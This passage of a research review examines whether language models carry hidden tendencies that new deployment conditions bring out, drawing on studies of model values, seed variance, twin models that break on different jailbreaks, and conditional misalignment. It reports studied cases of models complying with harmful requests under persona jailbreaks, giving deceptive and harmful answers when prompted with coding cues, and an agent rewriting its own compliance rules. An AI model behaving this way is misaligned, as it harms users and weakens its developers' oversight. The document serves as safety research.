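Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied values directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used each model's choices to estimate how much it valued each outcome. Their method gives each outcome x an average value μx and a spread σx, and sets the probability that the model prefers x to y at Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

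Mazeika and colleagues compared lists of different models' values and found that models with higher scores on a standard knowledge test had more similar preferences, including models from different families. They call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it, but they did not test that explanation.

The method can reveal preferences that ordinary questions miss. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. If large models share such preferences, they share something close to a hidden tendency.

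There is good reason to doubt that the results show this much, because smaller models answer less consistently, and inconsistency alone makes two models look different. In standard measurement theory, the observed correlation between two noisy measures equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities, or how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. Two models with identical preferences would therefore show a correlation of only 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5, and 0.9 if each had 0.9. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent, for example in being less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from clearer measurement of preferences that were similar all along. That would still fit the common-fault view, but it would remove the evidence that scale causes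 agreement.

A second problem is that models can agree closely on average across 500 outcomes and still disagree sharply about the few that matter. The models also had to choose between two options in words, with no real action at stake. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. This links the forced choices to open-ended answers, but not to what a model does when it controls a computer.

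### What a shift would look like

If the common-fault view is right, a deployment shift should produce a large mean shift and small differences between variants, as in the first outcome of the five-variant example. Those differences should be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, because differences in raw rates can grow even when the shift multiplies every variant's odds by the same amount. Suppose two variants misbehave in 0.1% and 0.2% of familiar tasks, and new conditions multiply the odds of misbehaviour by 400 for both. Their rates become about 29% and 44%, so the gap grows from 0.1 to about 15 percentage points, but the gap in log-odds stays the same. The common-fault view predicts that differences in log-odds are small before the shift and remain small after it. Comparisons of twin models and of training runs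 from different random seeds, which a later section covers, test this prediction more directly than the evidence above does.

Shared faults change the risk even if the average number of faulty models stays the same. Suppose a company deploys ten variants, each with a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one variant is faulty, but almost no chance that all ten are. If the variants share their faults completely, there is a 5% chance that all ten are faulty and a 95% chance that none is.

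A hidden fault is more dangerous in deployment if all the variants share it. No variant behaves differently enough from the others to raise an alarm, and the company has no sound variant to switch to. Using one model to check another may not help. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, the graders overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the mistake. A model that monitors related models could overlook a shared overreach for the same reason.

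Before deployment, though, a shared fault is easier to find, because a developer can test one variant under new conditions and learn how the others will behave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against judging monoculture by a quick analogy with agriculture, and that applies here because a farmer cannot test one plant against next year's pathogen to learn how the whole crop will fare. The same repair might also work for every variant. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless training examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. These advantages depend on someone testing under the new conditions before release.

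## The view that new conditions create the behaviour

According to the context view, a language model's behaviour depends largely on the prompt, the tools and the history of the task, so a new deployment can produce behaviour that no stored value explains. The stored-difference and common-fault views, by contrast, both assume that the model already has the tendency that a deployment shift brings out. If the context view is right, the new behaviour is not evidence of a flaw in the old tests, because there was no stored value to detect.

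### One model, many characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the theoretical case for this view. A language model predicts how a text will continue, so developers can make a chat assistant by starting the text with a description of a helpful character. The most likely continuation is then what such a character would write. Each exchange with the user adds to that description and may override it, so a conversation can lead the model to play a character its developers never intended. These characters come from the training text, which contains many stories about an AI that turns on humans to survive, and a suitable conversation can make playing that character the most likely continuation.

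Shanahan and colleagues compare the model's character to the secret object in the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model normally doesn't choose one, though it could commit to a choice by writing it in hidden notes. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits, but it may name a different one that also fits if the user regenerates the reply. In the same way, many characters fit a conversation at any point, and each reply rules some out. On this account, a chatbot that threatens a user has shown that it can play a threatening character, but this does not show that it has an agenda of its own.

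Role-play can drastically change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, put harmful questions to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked directly, and 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt first told them to play a character likely to comply.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and were unsure how well their account would fit models after further training. Marks and colleagues describe two pictures of what lies behind the Assistant, the character that post-training selects. In one, the language model has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. The second picture is close to Shanahan's, but Marks and colleagues do not choose between them.

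### Do stated values survive a change of question?

If a model has stable values, its answers to questions about them should not depend on how the questions are laid out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or with the full text of its choice. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

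The five models also judged pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Telling a model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did asking the model to give its reasons before its rating.

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to derive exchange rates between human lives. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose the neutral option every time on a five-point scale. The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, because post-training probably encourages them. A model that has to allocate something scarce may also have no neutral option, as on the four-point scale.

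*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence across 24 models. It compared each model's ranking of 16 abstract values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings usually agreed better when the models could decline to choose between abstract values. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few firm choices remained from which to rank the values.

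Most of these changes are to the form of a question, but the context view needs evidence about changes in the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) provide it in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script, or with no task at all.

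In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as how democratic they are or how beautiful their people are. Llama 3.3 70B's preferences changed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two tasks. Rewording the question changed them significantly in 10% of comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

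The other experiment used 50 of the outcomes from Mazeika's study. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of the changes concerned safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death, and it did this for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog and for none in the other three conditions.

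All five models favoured richer countries more when given no task than they did on average across the five conditions. A test with no task therefore measures behaviour in one particular context, and release tests have the same limit.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, a model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user wants. Second, not every measure shifts as much. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five rewordings of each prompt and reports that the rewordings moderately affected the values models claimed to hold but hardly affected the models' decisions in concrete scenarios.

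### Changes that come with memory and long tasks

A second version of the context view accepts that a model can have stable tendencies but holds that it may acquire them after release. An agent that rereads its own notes works from a different context than a fresh copy with the same weights. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) opens with an agent that could edit the file containing its personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and rewrote its rules on compliance, while its weights stayed the same. This is an anecdote, with no second copy for comparison and no measure of whether the agent's conduct changed too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described a scenario of drift through memory, which a later section covers.

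Lu and colleagues offer more systematic evidence, though only from short conversations. They had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of three models. They tracked the character each model was playing along what they call the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from the average of many other characters to its default Assistant. The models stayed near the Assistant in conversations about code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI.

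The drift seems to have been mostly a response to the user's latest message. That message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This fits the first version of the context view better than the second, because a lasting change should depend more on where the model had been before. Still, 15 turns is very short compared with several days of agent work, and Lu and colleagues did not study persistent memory.

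Differences that memory creates after deployment are not "released" in the geneticists' sense, because they did not exist before the shift. Two copies of a single variant could develop them. If five variants behave differently after a month at work, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether their weights or their notes caused the differences.

### Tendencies that depend on conditions

Defenders of stored differences can answer that a disposition to respond to a context in a certain way is itself in the weights. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) gives a formula that makes the point precise. For a model with weights θ, the probability of a reply y to a question x under a system prompt c (the developer's standing instructions) is πθ(y | x, c). The model's expression of a character p is the average score that its replies get for resembling p:

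E_p(θ; c, x) = average of s_p(x, y), with y drawn from πθ(· | x, c)

This average can be near zero under the default prompt and high under a prompt that asks for p, but the weights determine both values. A new prompt determines which one applies without changing the weights.

The same holds for twenty questions. The model has no secret object, but its weights and the conversation so far fix the probability of each object it might name. One variant might name an elephant half the time and another almost never. A user could not discover this difference between the models from a single game, but it would exist before anyone played.

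Biologists who study gene-by-environment interaction ask whether individuals with different genes respond differently to the same environment. They do not ask whether a gene or the environment produced a trait, since both did. In the HSP90 research on thale cress, every variety received the same drug, and each tended to develop its own kind of fault. The drug was necessary for the faults, but it could not explain why the varieties differed.

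Language models also differ in how they respond to the same change in conditions. When Lu and colleagues pushed models' internal activity away from the Assistant persona, Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, such as a childhood in São Paulo, while Gemma mostly presented itself as nonhuman. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, an authoritarian system prompt made most models' answers much more authoritarian but had no such effect on YandexGPT 5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Trhlik and colleagues found that the task significantly changed country preferences in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B. These models come from different developers or differ greatly in size, so the results do not show that sibling models would differ.

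Training can also change which characters a model tends to play. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on the characters' traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment recurs without being prompted.

Jeong's paper applies the genetic framing most explicitly. Its "Four Shell Model" treats weights as DNA, surrounded by layers of environment that range from hardware to instructions to conversation history. Jeong placed 720 agents, built on four small or mid-sized models, in a simulated economy and recorded which survived. The effect of the language condition on survival depended on the model (p = 0.039). Among the Mistral agents, 95% survived with one assigned persona and only 15% with another, while Claude Haiku's results hardly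 varied.

The paper is a useful example of the framing but weak evidence. It is a preprint by a single human author, who credits several AI models as research collaborators. The four models are unrelated, survival in a game is not a value, and 0.039 is a modest result. One index is also hard to interpret, because Jeong defines it as a difference between two survival rates but gives Mistral a score of 950.

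Estimates of how much variation comes from the model and how much from the context also need careful interpretation. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD. The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, and the choice of model 0.3%. This is weaker support for the context view than it appears, because the experimenters had told the models to differ by persona. Like heritability in biology, such percentages depend on how much the chosen conditions differ and how much the chosen individuals differ.

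### Repeating the new condition

The reply that the behaviour was already stored as a conditional disposition is untestable on its own. Everything a model does depends partly on its weights, so any behaviour would count as stored. The claim becomes testable when it is about differences between variants. Differences that recur each time the new condition is repeated were stored, while those that change at random between repeats arose during the run.

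Shanahan and colleagues suggest a similar test for a single model that makes a false statement. Regenerating the answer should give many different claims if the model is making things up, but answers that vary little if the falsehood comes from wrong information in the weights.

To illustrate the test, suppose a developer gives each of the five variants from the earlier example the harder job twice, starting with an empty memory each time. The table shows hypothetical rates of unauthorized action.

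| Variant | First run | Second run, if the differences were stored | Second run, if they arose during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| D | 45% | 41% | 10% |
| E | 80% | 78% | 25% |

All three columns have an average of about 30% and a wide spread, so a developer who ran the job once would see the same thing in either case. The last column could arise if an agent's notes amplified small accidents. An agent that got away with one shortcut might record it as the normal procedure and repeat it for the rest of the run. Each repeat must therefore start from an empty memory, because a second run that kept the notes would reproduce the differences whatever their source. If variant E developed bad habits from an empty memory every time and its siblings did not, the habits would be new but the tendency to form them would have been stored.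 The section on experiments covers how many repeats the test needs.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), models sorted values by importance ten times under the same conditions. At temperature zero, the correlation between repeats was 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.473 for GPT-5.1. A difference between two variants as inconsistent as GPT-5.1 would be hard to confirm from a few runs.

A repeatable difference also need not be a difference in values. Variant E might exceed its permissions whenever the instructions contain one particular phrase and never otherwise. That difference would be stored, but it would be too narrow to count as a value. To find out whether a difference is this narrow, the developer would have to vary the wording, the tools and the kind of work while keeping the new level of autonomy the same. The results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that many apparent values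 would prove narrower than their names imply.

When every variant responds alike, repeating an experiment cannot distinguish the context view from the common-fault view. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports convergent preferences among twenty models from ten providers. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They may share tendencies from similar training, or the choices on offer may have drawn the same response from any competent model. Either explanation would lead to the same agreement if the experiment were repeated.

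## Do models that look alike differ underneath?

On the stored-difference view, a model's hidden tendencies depend partly on chance, while on the common-fault view, related models should share them. Researchers can test these views by training the same kind of model many times and comparing the results. Older experiments measured skills, such as recognising images or judging whether one sentence follows from another. More recent ones measure how models refuse harmful requests, which is closer to values but not the same.

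### One score, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave underspecification its formal definition. A developer chooses a class F of possible models and a loss ℓ, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The risk of a model f is its average loss on data from the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = average of ℓ(f(X), Y), with (X, Y) drawn from P

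A developer trains a model to have low risk, meaning low average loss on the training distribution, and then tests it on examples held back at random from the same data. The training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models whose risk is close to the lowest possible. This does no harm if those models all behave alike everywhere. But if some of them behave differently on data from another distribution, the developer can't tell them apart with the held-back examples, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

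A standard model of epidemics shows how this can happen. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on a disease and the average time D for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days. But infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the starting value they chose for D determined the forecast.

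Underspecification can give each copy of a model a different fault. By contrast, a more familiar failure occurs when the training data reward the wrong thing. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any accurate model trained on those images would learn to use the marks, so every copy would fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

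Stress tests can tell the two apart. A stress test measures behaviour on inputs chosen to probe something the ordinary test leaves out. Some compare performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, and some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added snow. Others change a single input in a way that should not matter and check whether the answer changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a model that differed only in an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed, and confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on the ordinary test. They then looked for stress-test differences that were large, hard to predict from the ordinary score and too consistent to be noise.

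They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tested them on ordinary photographs, artificially degraded ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the spread in log-odds, calculated by dividing the spread by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | The same in log-odds |
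|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.11 points | 0.006 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 0.013 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 0.010 |
| Low or altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 0.10 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 0.15 |

The weights were the same in every test, so the wider spread on pixelated images is what geneticists call release. The spread is still about 25 times the ordinary one when measured in log-odds. But a large drop in average accuracy did not always bring a large release. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell by 50 points, yet the copies still scored about the same as one another. Some new conditions therefore affect all variants almost equally, and a developer could not tell which ones from the average alone.

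D'Amour and colleagues also found a theoretical reason to expect models that perform alike to have different weaknesses. They analysed a simple network with a random first layer. Two such networks can have the same error on ordinary data, yet a small shift in the inputs, designed against one of them, roughly triples its error while hardly affecting the other. Each network's random first layer determines which direction of shift harms it most.

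### Repeated trainings of BERT

In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped. On these, a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

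D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining by training five copies of BERT from different seeds and fine-tuning each one 20 times. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the stress-test results. The rank correlation between a copy's ordinary score and its score on the wider test that includes the swapped sentences was only 0.07, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped there. Scores on different stress tests were also only weakly related. If values behaved the same way, a variant that did well under one new condition might do badly under the next, so testers would need to try many conditions.

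One of these comparisons tested something close to values. The team measured how strongly each copy linked professions with gender when it judged whether two sentences meant similar things. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, although all of them did the basic task about equally well. On a separate benchmark for stereotypes, the five pretrained copies differed by 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

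Later research partly explains what McCoy and colleagues saw by showing that their 100 copies had settled on different solutions to the same problem. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the copies used grammar, and the others mostly ignored word order. Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups sit in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them.

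Some of the variation between seeds is noise from the finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.

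BERT is tiny by current standards and does not hold conversations or carry out tasks, so its instability may not carry over to modern assistants. A forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, suggests that a heavily pretrained model may already lie so deep in one basin that every fine-tuning run stays there and relies on the same features. If so, fine-tuning seeds should matter less as pretraining grows, and any remaining variety would have to come from pretraining. The post is speculative, but a much larger experiment has since produced results that fit it.

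### Twin language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. Testers usually try jailbreaks on one trained model and attribute the results to its data and safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a second model with the same data and safety training would fail on the same jailbreaks.

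Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of one-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It covers 25 data recipes (ways of choosing, filtering and mixing the training text), with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their seed. They put each of the 75 base models through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

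The correlation between two models' lists of rates measures how much the same prompts tend to succeed on both. Estimating each rate from only 20 answers adds noise, which lowers the correlation. The researchers therefore divided each correlation by √(r₁r₂), the reliability factor described earlier, so that two identical models would score 1.

Two models from the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call twins, had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for pairs from different runs of the same recipe and 0.779 for pairs from different recipes. This order held for all 25 recipes. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032.

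The difference between twins and models from separate runs held up in several checks. For the main recipe it was 0.171 at one billion parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.204 at 150 million. It hardly changed when the team replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public data. A more serious worry was that the AI system judging the answers missed many refusals. It put average compliance at 53%, which an audit reduced to 28%. Twins give similar answers, so a judge that repeated its mistakes on both would make them look more alike. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote them. On their labels the difference was 0.156, with a wide interval from 0.036 to 0.294, compared with 0.203 on the judge's labels for the same answers.

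The twins' near-identical results fit the forum post's argument about heavy pretraining, but comparing them with the 100 copies of BERT is not fair. The twins differed only in the order of their examples, while each copy of BERT also started fine-tuning with a new random output layer.

### Patterns of failure and rates of failure

The results are different for how often jailbreaks succeed on a model than for which ones succeed. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' overall jailbreak success rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These estimates are rough, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

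The correlations allow a similar split for the pattern of failures. Twin researchers treat the correlation between relatives as the share of variation that comes from what the relatives have in common. If a model's pattern is the sum of independent parts that come from something common to all 150 models, the recipe, the run and the post-training seed, then subtracting the correlations from one another gives the middle column of the table.

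| Source | Which prompts succeed on a model | How much models differ in overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 78% | not applicable |
| Data recipe | 3% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 2% | 19% |

The 78% is evidence for the common-fault view. Even models that share neither a data recipe nor a pretraining run fail mostly on the same prompts. All 150 models had the same safety post-training, which may explain part of the overlap.

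Some of the agreement is trivial, however, because almost any model refuses the most obviously harmful requests and gives way to the strongest attacks. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate the general strength of each attack and the general difficulty of each request and subtract both, leaving how each model handled particular combinations of the two. The gap between the correlation for twins and the correlation for models from separate runs then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the remaining variation is therefore specific to the individual run.

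The run's pattern is distinctive enough to identify the run. The team took one twin from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the most similar model among the other twins. This found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Matching models to their data recipe worked for only 24 of 50 models, though guessing would have worked for just two. Hidden variation can thus be easy to detect by comparing individual answers instead of totals.

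It also limits what a safety test can show. The attack that worked best on one model also worked best on its twin in 67% of cases, but on a model from another run of the same recipe in only 27%. A developer who patched the worst jailbreaks found on one run could not assume that a retrained model had the same weak points. Comparisons of overall rates were also unreliable. When the team compared the safety of two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite result from averaging all six models.

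### The same seed twice

Fixing the seed does not remove this variety. A pretraining seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data, and Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more with both unchanged. The three models had an average correlation of 0.844, not far above the 0.814 for models trained on the same recipe with different seeds and well below the 0.985 for twins. The two reruns used the same kind of hardware and software, but their correlation with each other was only 0.851.

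The remaining cause is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding slightly. Over a long training run, these differences evidently grow until the models fail on different prompts. In two further runs, the team copied only the starting weights or only the data order from another run. Neither increased the correlation detectably.

For the stored-difference view, this means that chance enters throughout training, and a developer cannot remove it by reusing the same seed. The reruns also show that a pretraining run is a better counterpart to an individual genome than a seed is, because reusing a seed does not reproduce the weights.

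### What the twin study leaves open

These results support the premise that chance affects which tendencies a training run produces, but only for refusals in small models. Extending the study would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a team that pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

Differences in refusal may also come from skill, since a model may comply because it fails to recognise a disguised request as harmful. A study of values would have to rule this out, for example by asking each model directly whether the request is harmful.

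The study also did not measure release, because its main results cover only jailbreak prompts and the researchers did not first select models that scored equally on ordinary tests. A shared set of prompts could miss conditional misalignment, which appears only when the input contains certain cues.

### Do larger models grow alike again?

If differences between runs shrink as models grow, results from small models would exaggerate the variety among deployed ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through training. They used five seeds per size and measured how far the models' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities p and q that two models give to each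 possible token s:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over s of p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

The measure is zero when the models' predictions are identical. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases. Until about step 16, all the models' predictions were almost uniform and barely changed. From step 16 to 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. From step 256 to about 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the surrounding words. After that they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models did not, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

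Every model's predictions kept improving throughout these phases, so in the third phase they were getting closer to the real text while moving away from each other. A developer who tracked only the average error would have seen steady progress.

The fourth phase supports the common-fault view, since it suggests that large enough models settle on a shared solution. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that more capable models have more similar preferences. But 410 million parameters is still very small, and in Chang's study, which tested models of up to a billion parameters, the difference between twins and separate runs fell only slightly from the smallest models to the largest.

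Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but ended training further apart on rare words than they had begun. This resembles cryptic variation, because training corrects predictions about common words far more often than predictions about rare ones. If the same holds for conduct, larger models might agree closely in everyday use and still differ in situations that their training hardly covered. The study measured only next-word predictions, so extending the finding to conduct is a guess.

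### How alike models respond to further training

Models can also look alike and then respond differently to the same further training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Fine-tuning made the models substantially more likely to comply in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

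The common direction is the more important result, because it looks like a mean shift. The nine-point gap is less impressive than it seems. The models chose their words partly at random, and with 440 requests, that randomness alone could typically produce a gap of as much as five points among five identical models. The nine-point gap is also the largest of many that the researchers compared.

They then fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the same questions, and its safety declined far less. So the new content caused most of the decline, and the seed had a smaller effect.

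Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The model scored as clearly less harmful than its parent on one benchmark and more harmful on another. An experiment on hidden differences would need several measures, since a single benchmark could create an apparent difference between variants or hide a real one.

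The clearest case of matched models that respond differently comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). The researchers made six branches from one partly pretrained billion-parameter model and trained each on a further 500 million tokens, equal to about 1% of the model's earlier training data. One branch trained on general web text, another on harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them, and the other four on filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic lessons or writing about norms. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, including the same safety examples.

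After this step the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro then trained them all to give more helpful answers, using the same preference data. The web-text branch's refusal rate fell 32.2 points and the safety-text branch's fell 24.0, although the safety-text branch had not started higher. The difference also appeared when the researchers rewarded both branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch.

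The four other branches gained little or no protection, so extra training alone was not the cause. The order of training also mattered: of two branches trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders, the one trained on the safety text last kept much more of its refusal. On one of the three benchmarks it lost 2.6 points, while the other lost 12.7. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests.

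This is an AI counterpart to the two versions of an enzyme that did the same job but responded differently to later mutations. It supports the claim that ordinary tests can miss differences that matter later. However, the experimenters created the difference by choosing the text, so the result doesn't show how often such differences arise by chance. Further training, not a new deployment, revealed the difference, and the effect depended heavily on the size of the final portion. The safety text protected about 9 points of refusal when it was 1% of the earlier training, 3 points at 0.1% and 0.5 points at 0.0125%. If the effect depends on the proportion, a model pretrained on four trillion tokens would need a final portion of about 40 billion tokens to show it at full strength.

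## Does safety training remove hidden tendencies or cover them?

Safety training is the closest AI counterpart of canalization, because it makes a model give acceptable replies to a wide range of prompts. The stored-difference view requires some hidden tendencies to survive this training. A change of conditions cannot bring out a tendency that training has erased, but it can bring out one that training has only restricted to certain conditions. The usual tests cannot distinguish the two cases, because the model behaves well in both.

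Researchers can check whether a remedy removes a bad tendency or only hides it by giving a model the tendency on purpose, applying the remedy, and then testing the model with prompts that resemble the bad training. Emergent misalignment suits this method because fine-tuning on insecure code is enough to produce it.

### Harmful data mixed with harmless data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether remedies that had worked in earlier studies still worked when the prompt contained cues from the bad training data. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each.

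Without special instructions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The researchers then repeated the questions, which had nothing to do with code, but told the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. At 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Even models whose data contained only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers.

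Under the coding instruction, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to programming. Averages hid differences between questions. For example, when the researchers offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment was highest at an intermediate mixture and lower when the data contained more insecure code. This pattern held when they trained six models at each of three mixtures.

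Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training data either by changing its behaviour in general or by learning behaviour tied to particular features of the prompt. Mixing in harmless chat discourages the general change. But the chat examples do not look like code, so nothing in the mixture shows the model behaving well in a coding context. On this account, the model learned a conditional tendency from the start, rather than acquiring a general one that the mixture then hid.

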